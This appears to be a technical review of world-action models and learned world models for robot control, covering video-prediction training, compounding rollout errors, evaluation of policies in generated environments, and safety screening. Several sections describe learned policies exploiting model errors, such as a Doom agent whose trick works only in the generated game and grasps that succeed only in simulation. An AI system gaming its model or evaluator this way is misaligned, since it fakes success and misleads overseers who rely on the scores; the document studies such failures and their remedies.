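Generating video takes most of a world-action model's time. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked whether a robot still needs to generate video after training. Their model learns to generate future video and actions together, but a mask prevents the action expert from using the future frames. At run time, the model can therefore skip those frames, process the current image once and generate the actions. Any benefit from training on video has to come from better features for the current image.

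They compared this model with two versions that generate the future at run time and a third that was never trained to predict video. All four started from the original Wan2.2-5B. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Version | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM, no future at run time | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| Future and actions together | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| Future first, then actions | 91.3 | 98.0 |
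| No video prediction in training | 83.8 | 93.5 |

When folding a real towel, the version without video training succeeded only 10 per cent of the time. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to produce actions, compared with 810 for the version that generates the future first. Yuan and colleagues concluded that video prediction may be useful mainly during training. *Future Prediction as Training-Only Video Supervision for Pretrained VLA Policies* (2026) takes the same approach with π0.5, adding a video predictor during training without changing how the policy produces actions.

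In this experiment, the version that first generates the future reached 97.6 per cent on LIBERO-Long without any pretraining on robot video. OpenWAM's 68.4 per cent, and therefore its large gain, probably reflects how poorly the unadapted generator suited its causal design rather than a general need for thousands of hours of robot video.

The replies to Fast-WAM accept its results but object that the test conditions were too close to the training data. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) used the same generator and training settings in harder tests. They compared generating the future together with the actions to leaving it out at run time. Success rates are again in per cent.

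| Test | Future generated | Future left out |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 97.8 | 96.9 |
| Altered scenes (LIBERO-Plus) | 67.7 | 53.8 |
| 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0 | 88.5 |
| New tasks, no data | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| New tasks, video without actions | 69.9 | 5.9 |

The gap in the last row follows partly from the design. The extra video trains only the video network, and an action expert without access to predicted frames can make little use of what that network has learned. The gap still matters in practice because video of a task is much easier to collect than robot demonstrations.

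Zhou and colleagues then varied how many of the ten steps the video network ran to generate the future. Running only the first step beat leaving out the future by 8 to 90 percentage points, depending on the test. The other nine steps added at most 1.8 points. At the first step, the slots for future frames contain only noise, but the training objective suggests why they still help. The network has to predict the difference between the noise ε and the future Y. Its input contains ε but nothing specific about Y, so its best output is ε − E[Y | h]. To produce that, the network has to estimate the average future, and the action expert can read the features computed for that estimate.

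Simple-WAM builds on this finding. It makes one pass over pure noise, and half of its training is on that case. It reached 79.5 per cent on the altered scenes and took 75 milliseconds, compared with 287 for generating the future and 62 for leaving it out.

An average is less useful when there are several good futures, such as passing an obstacle on either side. *iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) reports that conditioning actions on features from unrelated random noise fits diverse recordings poorly. Flow matching pairs each future with one noise vector, so during training the model runs the recorded future backwards to find its noise. It then makes a single pass from that noise and trains the action expert on the resulting features, which therefore belong to the same future as the recorded actions. At run time, drawing a random noise vector amounts to picking one possible future without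 generating it. To make a single pass informative, the network learns the average direction over a long stretch of the path from noise to video, instead of the direction at one point.

Kapoor and colleagues also trained Fast-WAM and a future-first model on DROID, a large and varied collection of real robot demonstrations. On unseen tasks in simulation, Fast-WAM succeeded in 9.2 per cent of trials and the future-first model in 96.7 per cent. On real robots, with 20 trials of each of three tasks, Fast-WAM succeeded in 13.3 per cent and the future-first model in 80.0 per cent. iWAM came close to the future-first model's success rate in simulation with about a sixth of the delay.

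The size of the gap depends heavily on the data. When the same researchers trained on LIBERO and tested on its altered version, LIBERO-Pro, the future-first model led by only 3 to 7 points. Fast-WAM's conclusion that training on video is enough holds for familiar tasks. In unfamiliar situations, the action expert does much better if the model computes something about the future at run time, though the model mostly doesn't need to generate a finished video. *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) pursues the same goal by predicting a short sequence of latent actions instead of frames.

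### What imitation can achieve in principle

None of these experiments shows whether predicting a future lets a robot do better than the people it learned from. *On the Capability Separation*, published in August 2026, addresses this by comparing a world-action model with a policy that simply imitates recorded actions. It makes five assumptions:

- Both receive the same history when they act.
- Both learn from the same recordings, without trying actions themselves.
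- Both can represent the true distributions.
- Training finds the exact optimum, as if the data were unlimited.
- The world-action model samples its futures and actions from the distributions it has learned, without favouring some futures over others.

Under these assumptions the two policies behave identically, because averaging P(A | Y, h) over the predicted futures gives P(A | h), as it did for the cup. If the demonstrator used no information missing from h, both also reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour over a whole episode. When learning is imperfect, small differences can accumulate. If the two policies' action probabilities differ by at most ε at each step, their behaviour over T steps can differ by up to 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ, which is 63 per cent when ε is 1 per cent and T is 100.

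A policy learned in a world model is instead trained to maximise the expected benefit of its actions. Imitation keeps any gap between the demonstrator and the best policy, whereas a perfect optimiser with an exact model of interventions closes it. In the cup example, a world-action model that imitates the people topples 10.6 per cent of cups, as they did, while a planner with a correct model of shoves topples 80 per cent.

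The theorem is compatible with the gains measured above, because real systems don't meet its assumptions. OpenWAM and Video Prediction Policy 2 learn from extra video, and every robot has too few demonstrations to learn their distribution exactly. Seeing the future during training can make the action easier to infer, and features learned from video can carry over to new scenes. Both help the model learn the demonstrators' behaviour from limited data, but neither trains the robot to choose a better action that the demonstrators seldom took.

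A policy may nevertheless contain knowledge that it doesn't use to compare options explicitly. Richens and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent capable enough across a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, and that an analyst can recover this model from the agent's policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

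An agent's behaviour can reveal its model. Suppose an agent is about to push 100 cups gently, and an analyst lets it bet on whether more than 30 will fall. If the agent is competent, its choice indicates whether it treats the chance of a cup falling as above or below roughly 0.3. The analyst can narrow the estimate by repeating the offer with other numbers, even if the agent never states a probability.

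The theorem does not show that such an agent plans. The analyst extracts the predictions, and the agent may go straight from a goal to an action without simulating anything or comparing alternatives. The theorem also does not imply that the model is a separate component or can generate video. It applies only to agents that are competent across many goals, so it guarantees little about a robot policy that succeeds on the tasks in its demonstrations and fails on most others.

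## Prediction errors and how planners and learners exploit them

A world model that is nearly right about each step can be badly wrong about a whole plan, because a rollout feeds every prediction back in as the input to the next. Suppose that, from any state, the model's prediction of the next state is off by at most a distance e. Suppose also that the real dynamics magnify differences by at most a factor L, so that two states a distance d apart are at most Ld apart after the same action. If a rollout is already off by d_t, the next step can multiply that error by L and add e:

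d_{t+1} ≤ L d_t + e.

After H steps from a correct starting state, the error is therefore at most

e(1 + L + … + L^{H−1}) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

With e = 1 cm and H = 10 steps, the bound is about 26 cm for L = 1.2. As L approaches 1, the bound approaches H × e, or 10 cm. For L = 0.8, which might describe a marble settling in a bowl, the error never exceeds 5 cm, however long the rollout is.

The bound describes the worst case, in which all the errors are in the same direction. If L is 1 and each step adds an independent error of about 1 cm in either direction at random, the total error after ten steps is usually about 3 cm.

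### Why generated video drifts

The assumption of a moderate L fails when objects make contact. A gripper that closes a few millimetres too far to the left may miss a mug's handle and leave the mug on the table. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee et al., 2026), which presents a method for training robot policies partly in generated video, found that most of its model's errors arose while the robot was interacting with objects.

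Video models also lose information about objects that have gone out of view. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, whose world model generates the video game Minecraft from the player's mouse and keyboard inputs. The model keeps 9.6 seconds of video in memory, compared with 0.8 to 1.6 seconds for earlier models of the game. If a player looks away from a chest for more than 9.6 seconds, the model's input no longer contains any record of the chest. Items in the player's inventory also sometimes change over time. An earlier model, Oasis, by contrast, added large structures that the player had never built after the player placed just a few blocks.

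The bound also requires the one-step error to stay below e in the states the model predicts, but training usually checks the error only on recorded frames. During a rollout, the model receives its own slightly flawed frames, which differ from anything in the recordings, so its next error may be larger than e. Engineers can prepare the model for this by adding noise to the past frames during training. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports stable rollouts of hundreds of frames with this method. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also gives the model the first real frame of the episode at every step, as a fixed reference for the scene's layout. Its rollouts still drifted, with a measure of the visual difference between generated and real images rising from 0.047 for 128-frame rollouts to 0.091 for 512-frame ones.

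### Why the winning plan is overrated

A planner that compares many plans picks the one with the highest predicted value, which may rank first because it is good or because the model overrates it. Suppose all the candidates are equally good, and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. The planner then picks the candidate with the largest error in its favour, so it overrates its choice by about 1.5s on average with 10 candidates and 2.5s with 100, even though the model is unbiased for each candidate.

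In that example the choice does no harm, since all the plans are equally good. It does harm when the model is less accurate about worse plans. Suppose nine in ten candidates are ordinary pushes with a true value of 0, and the model's errors for them have a standard deviation of 0.5. The rest are unusual pushes with a true value of −1, and their errors have a standard deviation of 2 because the recordings contain few such pushes. With 10 candidates, an unusual push looks best about one time in five. With 100, it looks best about three times in four. The average true value is −0.1 for a push chosen at random, about −0.2 for the best-looking of 10, and about −0.75 for the best-looking of 100.

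This may be what happened in IRASim's Push-T test, where an agent using a model trained only on expert pushes performed worse as it considered more proposals. Replanning corrects the planner's estimate of the current state, but the planner can choose another overrated movement from there.

### A wrong model and a wrong goal

Model exploitation occurs when a planner or learner favours actions whose predicted results are good only because the model is wrong. For example, when Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy in their generated version of Doom with very little randomness, it found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing. The policy survived about 2,100 time steps in the generated game but only about 190 in the real one, slightly fewer than a policy that moved at random. More randomness made the trick unreliable, so they had to tune the amount.

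A badly specified goal can produce behaviour that looks like exploitation of model errors. For example, a robot's goal might be a camera image of a clean table. If the model wrongly predicts that waving the arm will make the crumbs vanish, a planner that chooses to wave is exploiting the model, and a more accurate model would prevent this. If the robot instead throws a cloth over the crumbs, the model may have predicted the resulting image perfectly. The fault is in the goal, and a perfect model would help the planner find such solutions more reliably.

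*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation in terms of rankings. Let J(π) be the average total reward of policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) its average total reward in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

The paper proves that any model that ranks policies differently from the real environment reverses the order of at least one pair, except in trivial cases where every policy scores the same. Considering only good policies does not avoid the problem, because it also occurs among policies whose real performance is within a small margin of the best. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions.

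Some reversals are too small to matter. The paper therefore also asks when the model and the real environment can both prefer opposite policies by more than a tolerance ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and let δ be the largest amount by which the model can misjudge the probability of any set of next states after any action. No reversal larger than ε can occur if the effective planning horizon is at most

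H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards with each step. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the model ten times more accurate extends it only to about 33 steps. The guarantee also depends on the model's worst prediction. If the model gets one transition completely wrong, such as the moment a cup slips from a robot's grip, then δ = 1 and the safe horizon is two steps, even if every other prediction is exact.

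### Training a policy inside a generated environment

Training a policy by reinforcement learning in a generated environment exploits a model's errors the most. A planner compares a few hundred plans and then receives a real observation, whereas a learner may go through thousands of updates without one. Each update makes the policy more likely to repeat whatever the model rewarded. As the policy changes, its behavior also moves away from the recordings the model learned from. Wu and colleagues point out that errors then build up along the trajectories the policy chooses.

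The full training loop has five steps:

1. Start from a real observation and let the policy act in the world model, which predicts each new observation.
2. Score the resulting rollout, usually with a separate network that judges whether the task succeeded.
3. Update the policy to make the actions in high-scoring rollouts more likely.
4. Run the new policy in the real environment and record what happens.
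5. Train the model on the new recordings and return to step 1.

In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues that agents should practise mostly in a world model wherever real actions are slow, expensive or dangerous. Occasional real trials would improve both the agent and the model.

Dreamer 4 goes through only the first three steps. Hafner and colleagues trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, and the agent did not enter the real game until the final test, which consisted of 1,000 one-hour episodes in new worlds. It obtained a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of episodes, an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and a diamond in 0.7 per cent. An experienced human usually finds a diamond in about 20 minutes. An agent that started from the vision-language model Gemma 3 and learned only by imitation made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent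 of episodes. Dreamer 4's policy was already better than that agent's after the imitation stage. Practice in the model improved it further, with larger gains on harder items, so the practice was useful despite the model's errors.

WMPO, VLAW and WoVR apply the loop to vision-language-action policies for robots. WMPO generates a group of rollouts from the same starting image and compares each result R_i with the others:

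A_i = (R_i − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If two of eight rollouts succeed, each success has A = 1.73 and each failure has A = −0.58. Training makes actions with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If the model predicted the two successes wrongly, the policy still learns from them just as strongly. VLAW uses a simpler rule and trains the policy to imitate only the successful rollouts, both real and generated.

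The table shows success rates in per cent. The middle column gives the rate for the best comparison method that used the same number of real attempts but no world model.

| Test | Before | Real attempts only | With world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMPO, simulator, 128 attempts | 33.6 | 37.3 | 47.1 |
| WMPO, simulator, 1,280 attempts | 33.6 | 42.4 | 57.6 |
| WMPO, real robot | 53 | 60 | 70 |
| VLAW, real robot, first round | 46.0 | 64.8 | 74.4 |
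| VLAW, real robot, second round | 46.0 | 75.2 | 86.8 |
| WoVR, simulator, one demonstration per task | 40.5 | 44.6 | 69.5 |

WMPO's real-robot test had only 30 trials per method, and its lead over the comparison method was three successes, which could be chance. VLAW's evidence is stronger. Its robot stacked blocks, opened books, wiped a whiteboard, scooped snacks and drew circles, with 50 trials of each task. In the second round it succeeded in 217 of 250 trials, compared with 188 for a policy that imitated only its real successes. But that comparison policy learned nothing from failed attempts, and another method might have made better use of the same data.

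Practice in the model can also teach skills that demonstrations lack. In WMPO's simulated tests, a robot had to fit a square piece over a stick. When the piece hit the stick, the original policy kept pushing until time ran out, because its demonstrations contained no collisions. After training in the model, the policy lifted the piece, realigned it and tried again.

The results on longer tasks are less encouraging. When Jiang and colleagues ran WMPO on LIBERO-Long, the success rate was 13.8 per cent before and after training, which they attribute to an unreliable model. Their method, WoVR, reached 35.8 per cent, but it uses a larger video generator as well as new safeguards, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. On two real robots, WoVR raised success from 51.1 to 80.0 per cent and from 15.5 to 28.9 per cent. WMPO also raised it both times, but by less.

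### Successes that happen only in the model

The most dangerous error for a learner is when the model generates a success for an action that fails in reality. MiraBench found many such errors by altering commands so that they should fail. Guo and colleagues gave their world model the recorded actions from 50 clips of a robot handling an object, and checked whether each generated interaction succeeded or failed as the real one had.

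| Model trained on | Real successes shown as successes | Real failures shown as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 28 of 30 | 11 of 20 |
| Demonstrations and the policy's own attempts | 26 of 30 | 1 of 20 |

If a policy actually succeeds half the time, these rates imply that about 37 per cent of the successes generated by the demonstration-trained model would be false. A policy that imitated those rollouts would learn partly from its own failures. With the policy's attempts added to the training data, about 5 per cent would be false. The second model also had more data in total, so the failures may not explain the whole improvement. But a general gain in accuracy hardly explains the pattern, because the model became much better at recognising failures and slightly worse at recognising successes.

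The network that judges whether rollouts succeed can also add false successes. When Guo and colleagues asked a fine-tuned vision-language model for a yes-or-no verdict, it labeled 8 of 18 failed attempts as successes. They therefore accepted a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced the number of false successes. Such errors arise in evaluating the goal rather than in predicting the dynamics, so they would remain even if the video were perfect.

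Dreamer 4 has two safeguards against optimistic predictions. First, its policy learns by imitation from selected recordings in which the player completed a task, but its world model learns to predict only from recordings drawn uniformly. Otherwise, successes would be far more common in the world model's training data than they really are. Second, the part of the network that predicts the future has no access to the current task. In the recordings, a player who is trying to make a pickaxe often ends up with one, so a model given the task could predict a pickaxe whatever the agent did.

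### Errors where the data are thin

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that such errors are mainly a problem of coverage. They trained a 350-million-parameter model, similar in design to Dreamer 4, on 200 simulated control tasks and sorted its failures into three kinds:

- The encoder and decoder misrepresent the scene before any prediction begins. Given an unfamiliar maze, for example, they may put the agent in the right place but draw the walls of a maze from the training data.
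- The prediction hardly responds to the action.
- The rollout departs from anything possible, as when a ball in the game Pong jumps back into play after a point.

In the tasks for which Hansen and Wang mapped the data, errors were concentrated in positions that rarely appeared in the recordings. They also tested three warning signals that can be computed without knowing the correct answer. The first decodes a predicted code into an image, encodes the image again and measures how far the result is from the original code. The second measures how much the prediction changes during the last denoising steps. The third generates the next step several times from different random noise and measures the spread. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the rollout's actual error.

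They then tried to improve the coverage of the training data, which originally contained far more frames from long games than from short manipulation tasks. Drawing equally from every task raised the accuracy of rollouts by 0.88 decibels and made predictions depend more on the action, although some of the gain may come from the extra training. They also used several methods to collect 50 episodes for each of ten new tasks, retrained the model on these episodes and used it for planning, which was scored from 0 to 1.

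| Additional data for the new tasks | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| No movement | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen for a high warning signal | 0.325 |
| Expert | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All of these | 0.390 |

Data from random actions made the generated video far more accurate but did not improve planning. More data help a planner only if they cover the situations its plans lead to. The smaller differences in the table are uncertain because each score comes from three episodes per task. Hansen and Wang also worked only in simulators, where the recordings have no sensor noise. Their explanation leaves out confounding, which can make a model wrong even about an action common in its data.

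### Limiting exploitation

The growth of errors suggests keeping rollouts short. MBPO, one of the methods in the survey by Wang and colleagues, starts short rollouts from recorded states. With e = 1 cm and L = 1.2, two steps can go wrong by at most 2.2 cm. But two steps rarely show whether a task succeeds, so the learner has to estimate everything that follows:

r̂_0 + γ r̂_1 + γ² V(ŝ_2),

where r̂ is a predicted reward and V is a learned estimate of all later reward. If V overrates some state, the policy will learn to go there, however accurate the two steps are. Zhu and colleagues chose complete rollouts for WMPO because they found short ones hard to score and easy for a policy to exploit. WoVR makes a compromise by starting some rollouts from real images taken shortly before the policy failed. These rollouts can be short and still reach the outcome, but they require a real failure to start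 from.

Another approach is to train several models and distrust predictions on which they disagree. This works for errors that differ between models. Suppose each model's error has a part with standard deviation s that is its own and a part with standard deviation c that all the models share. The error of the average over K models then has the variance

c² + s²/K.

Adding models reduces only the second term, and their disagreement reveals only s. Wang and colleagues report that EmbodiedSkills, which uses this disagreement, raised success from 76.3 to 78.6 per cent on one set of simulated tasks and from 33.9 to 36.8 per cent on another. These small gains come from the whole system, not from the use of disagreement alone. The system's three models share their training data and image encoder, so all three predictions omit any object that the encoder misses.

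MOPO, a method for learning from fixed recordings, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty. In the example with ordinary and unusual pushes, let u be the standard deviation of the error. With λ = 2, the share of cases in which an unusual push wins among 100 candidates falls from about 75 to about 5 per cent. The penalty would exclude unusual pushes just as firmly if they were better than ordinary ones.

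The result also depends on u being accurate. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a network to estimate how unreliable each generated rollout is and gives doubtful rollouts less weight in training. It outperformed existing methods on LIBERO, but the network learns from hand-designed signs of error, such as inconsistent depth, and may miss other kinds of error. Hansen and Wang's signals could also serve as u, but a correlation of 0.80 on recorded sequences might not hold once a policy is trained against the penalty, because the policy would be drawn to states where the model is wrong and the signal is low.

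A learner can also stay close to behaviour that the recordings contain. Guo and colleagues describe the policy that results from weighing predicted benefit against distance from a reference policy π_ref:

π(a | o) ∝ π_ref(a | o) exp(A(o, a)/β).

A is the predicted advantage of an action, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Suppose the reference policy takes some action once in 1,000 times, and the model wrongly gives it an advantage of 1 over all the others. The new policy takes that action about 3 per cent of the time with β = 0.3 and 96 per cent of the time with β = 0.1. Dreamer 4 similarly penalises departures from its imitation policy, whereas WMPO omits the penalty to encourage new behaviour. Staying close to the reference limits real improvements as much as false ones, and it does not protect against model errors about actions the reference policy often takes.

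Training the model on new recordings from the current policy corrects its errors in the states that policy visits. VLAW's drop from eleven false successes to one is the clearest measured effect of any of these remedies. Wu and colleagues describe another system, World-VLA-Loop, that also trains the model on the updated policy's attempts, because a fixed simulator fails most often in states that only the changed policy visits. This method requires real trials. VLAW used 50 for each of five tasks in each of two rounds, and someone had to reset the scene after every trial. The next policy can run into errors that the last one never reached, so the model needs new data for as long as the policy keeps changing. If a failure would injure someone or destroy the robot, engineers can't let the policy fail just to collect training data.

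## Testing policies and screening unsafe actions in generated environments

Testing a robot policy takes many physical trials, and someone usually has to reset the scene after each one. In a generated environment, the policy acts on predicted frames instead, and engineers count how often it succeeds. They can also use a world model to check a single action before the robot carries it out. Both uses require the model to predict failures correctly, and MiraBench found that many models do this badly.

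### Running a policy on predicted frames

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, tested policies with the following loop:

1. Give the policy a real image of the starting scene and an instruction.
2. Let the policy choose one or more actions.
3. Use the world model to predict the frames that would follow.
4. Give the policy the latest predicted frame and repeat until time runs out.
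5. Have a person or a vision-language model judge from the video whether the task succeeded.

The estimated success rate is the share of rollouts that the judge accepts, so errors in either the world model or the judge can make it wrong. Prediction errors also affect what the policy does next. For example, if a carrot fades from the predicted frames, the policy may stop reaching for it.

To check such estimates, researchers run the same policies on real robots. With x_i as the real success rate of policy i, y_i as the predicted rate, and x̄ and ȳ as the averages, the Pearson correlation is

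r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √[Σ(x_i − x̄)² Σ(y_i − ȳ)²].

It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. A second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), concerns only the order of the policies. For each policy, it takes the largest gap in real performance between that policy and any other that the prediction ranks in the wrong order relative to it. The MMRV is the average of these gaps over all the policies.

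Suppose two evaluators, X and Y, predict the success rates of four policies, in per cent.

| Policy | Real | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 40 | 60 |

X has a correlation of 1 and an MMRV of 0, even though it predicts only half the true success rate for every policy. Y has a correlation of 0.8. It ranks C and D in the wrong order, and their true success rates differ by 0.20, so its MMRV is (0 + 0 + 0.20 + 0.20)/4 = 0.10. But Y's predictions are closer on average, with a mean error of 10 percentage points compared with 25 for X. X is the better choice for finding the best policy, but it would give a badly wrong estimate of how often policy D fails, unless real trials had already shown that it halves every rate.

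### Comparisons with real robots

*WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) developed the method further and tested vision-language-action policies from real starting images. Papernotes' online summary of the paper gives the success rates, in per cent, for three policies on 17 tasks with ten trials each.

| Policy | Real robot | WorldGym |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 18.5 | 15.5 |
| Octo | 20.0 | 23.8 |
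| OpenVLA | 70.6 | 67.4 |

WorldGym ranked the policies in the correct order, and the correlation across individual tasks was 0.78. But RT-1-X and Octo differed by only two or three of 170 real-world trials, which could easily be chance. The result therefore mainly shows that WorldGym can detect OpenVLA's 50-point lead.

In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) ran the same policies and tasks in five newer world models. Yang also co-wrote *WorldGym*. With ten denoising steps, the correlation over all 51 combinations of policy and task was only 0.49 to 0.62. With two steps, which take less computing, it fell to between 0.15 and 0.21 for three of the models, and these wrongly ranked Octo above OpenVLA. The other two models used compressed image codes trained to change predictably over time. They still ranked the policies correctly with two steps, with correlations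 of 0.51 and 0.67.

Agreement between predicted and real success was often weaker across tasks within a single policy. For RT-1-X, the correlation across the 17 tasks was between 0.01 and 0.24 with ten steps. A world model can therefore identify the better of two policies but predict poorly which tasks either one will fail.

Scardecchia and Yang also tested their judge, Claude Opus 5.5, on 48 videos of real robots. It accepted all 24 successes but also 6 of the 24 failures. If it accepted a quarter of failures in general, a policy that succeeded 20 per cent of the time would score 40 per cent even in a perfect world model, and one that succeeded 70 per cent of the time would score 77.5 per cent. These scores would rank the two policies correctly but overstate how often each succeeds.

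The early version of WorldGym had a different bias. It underestimated the success of actions like those in its training data and overestimated the success of unfamiliar ones. This could give a policy that took unfamiliar actions an unfair advantage over a conventional one.

Many robot policies use several cameras, so a world model has to generate views that agree with each other. Ctrl-World, which is based on the video generator Stable Video Diffusion, produces several views and, according to Wu and colleagues, adds a memory to support longer rollouts. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) cites Ctrl-World and WorldGym as evidence that world models can indicate both the relative and absolute performance of policies on familiar tasks.

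Choromanski and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Veo 2 to predict four camera views of a two-armed robot. They compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions were misspelled or in another language. People judged each eight-second rollout. The model ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low. One possible reason is that errors in the generated frames disrupted the policies.

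They then used an image editor to change the starting scenes and built physical copies of the edited scenes to check the predictions. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that added toys would reduce performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar target object the most. The correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV 0.06, though both figures come from only a handful of conditions. The videos also suggested why the policy failed. For example, when told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl, it went for a banana. Checking all these predictions took more than 1,600 real trials.

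Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, used a much smaller model. For each task they trained it on about 600 episodes of play data, which one person could collect in around six hours. The model runs at 15 frames per second on a single consumer graphics card. They tested four kinds of policy on pushing a T-shaped block, routing a rope, grasping a mug and sweeping up a pile, with 20 starting positions for each task. Correlations between simulated and real scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.99, though the simulated scores were slightly too high on every task except pushing.

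These are good results, but the starting positions came from the simulator's own training distribution. The comparison also included policies from intermediate stages of training. This probably widened the range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

*Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* reports a correlation of 0.989 between results from 4,188 generated rollouts of eight policies and a real-world leaderboard. Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* evaluates the company's own model. People who watched the generated videos correctly identified the best and worst of eight policies but misordered some of the middle six. Runway states that the study tests rankings, not absolute success rates.

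*GigaWorld-1* (2026) studied what makes some world models better evaluators than others, using more than 324,000 rollouts in seven models. It found that reliability depends on the training data, how actions are represented and the model's memory, among other things. Veo's success rates were too low and the Interactive World Simulator's were mostly too high, so no single correction would work for every model.

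### When the policy has practised in the model

The policies in the WorldGym, Veo and Interactive World Simulator comparisons had learned from real recordings. A policy trained inside a world model is harder to judge in that model, because it may have learned to exploit the model's errors. Wu and colleagues warn that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new states or exploits an artefact.

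Suppose a policy succeeds in 40 per cent of real trials and the world model predicts this rate correctly. After the policy trains in the model, its real success rate rises to 50 per cent. In another 30 per cent of trials, however, it uses a sloppy grasp that works in the model but fails in reality. The success rate estimated in the model is then 80 per cent, and running more rollouts reduces the sampling error without correcting the overestimate.

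A second world model helps if it makes the same mistake less often. If it accepted only a third of the sloppy grasps, it would report 60 per cent, and the 20-point gap would reveal an error. But a second model trained on the same recordings may also lack examples of sloppy grasps failing. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) avoids this problem by training policies in learned environments and testing them in a conventional simulator, whose physics does not come from the learned model. That simulator can also have errors, so the benchmark separately tests transfer to physical robots.

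*World-Gymnast* (2026) tests its policies in WorldGym and on real robot arms at AutoEval, a testing station where another policy resets the scene between trials. Wang, Syed and colleagues also used real robots to check policies trained on simulated data. People controlled the generated robot to record 100 demonstrations per task. One kind of policy scored 87.9 per cent on average when trained on these demonstrations and 90.3 when trained on real ones. Another scored 76.2 with simulated demonstrations and 73.6 with real ones. A third, π0.5, did worse with simulated demonstrations, scoring 73.1 compared with 88.8.

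A few real trials can correct a biased estimate. Suppose the world model predicts that a policy will succeed in 80 per cent of 1,000 starting scenes. Engineers then run the policy on the real robot in 50 of these scenes. It succeeds in 52 per cent of them, whereas the model predicted 82 per cent for the same 50. Subtracting the 30-point difference from the original 80 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 50 per cent. The correction is only as reliable as the 50 trials, and engineers need to repeat it when the policy changes.

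### Looking for unsafe behaviour

Some tests are too dangerous to run on a real robot, so Choromanski and colleagues used their Veo model for red teaming, which means deliberately looking for situations where a system behaves badly. They generated images of a robot's table together with user requests, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to filter them. Each scene had to contain a hazard that the robot could recognise only by combining the image with the request. They also left out obviously unsafe requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a filter can reject those without a rollout.

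In one rollout, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", and the gripper touched a person's hand next to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it, which could have broken the screen. When the researchers recreated these scenes with physical props, the policy behaved in the same unsafe ways.

The study gives examples of confirmed hazards but does not report how many predicted hazards were false alarms or how many real ones the model missed. Missed hazards are likely to involve contact, since the researchers say contact with small objects is still difficult to simulate. In one rollout, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. This kind of search can show that a policy is unsafe, but finding no hazards is weak evidence that it is safe.

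### Screening an action before the robot carries it out

While it works, a robot can also use a world model to predict the result of a proposed action and estimate the risk of harm. It then allows the action, replaces it with a safer one, or stops. Stopping can be dangerous, for example when a car stops on a motorway.

The simplest estimate of risk is the share of predicted futures in which something goes wrong. This estimate requires many rollouts when accidents are rare. If an action causes harm 1 per cent of the time, there is an 82 per cent chance that 20 independent rollouts from a perfect model will show no harm.

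*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) builds safety into planning and learning by predicting costs separately from rewards. Its objective is

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b,

where J_R is the policy's expected total reward, J_C is its expected total cost, such as the number of collisions, and b is a limit. Its planner samples action sequences in a world model. If enough of them stay within the limit, it keeps those with the highest reward, and otherwise it looks for lower costs. In simulated tasks this reduced costs almost to zero. But the constraint applies to an average. With b = 0.05, and ignoring discounting, a policy that crashed once in every 20 episodes would still satisfy it.

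A check that looks only one step ahead can also miss a crash until it is too late to prevent. Suppose a car is 3 metres from a wall and moving at 3 metres per step, and can reduce its speed by at most 1 metre per step. If it brakes now, it will be 1 metre from the wall after one step and will hit it on the next. A one-step prediction shows no collision, although the crash is already unavoidable.

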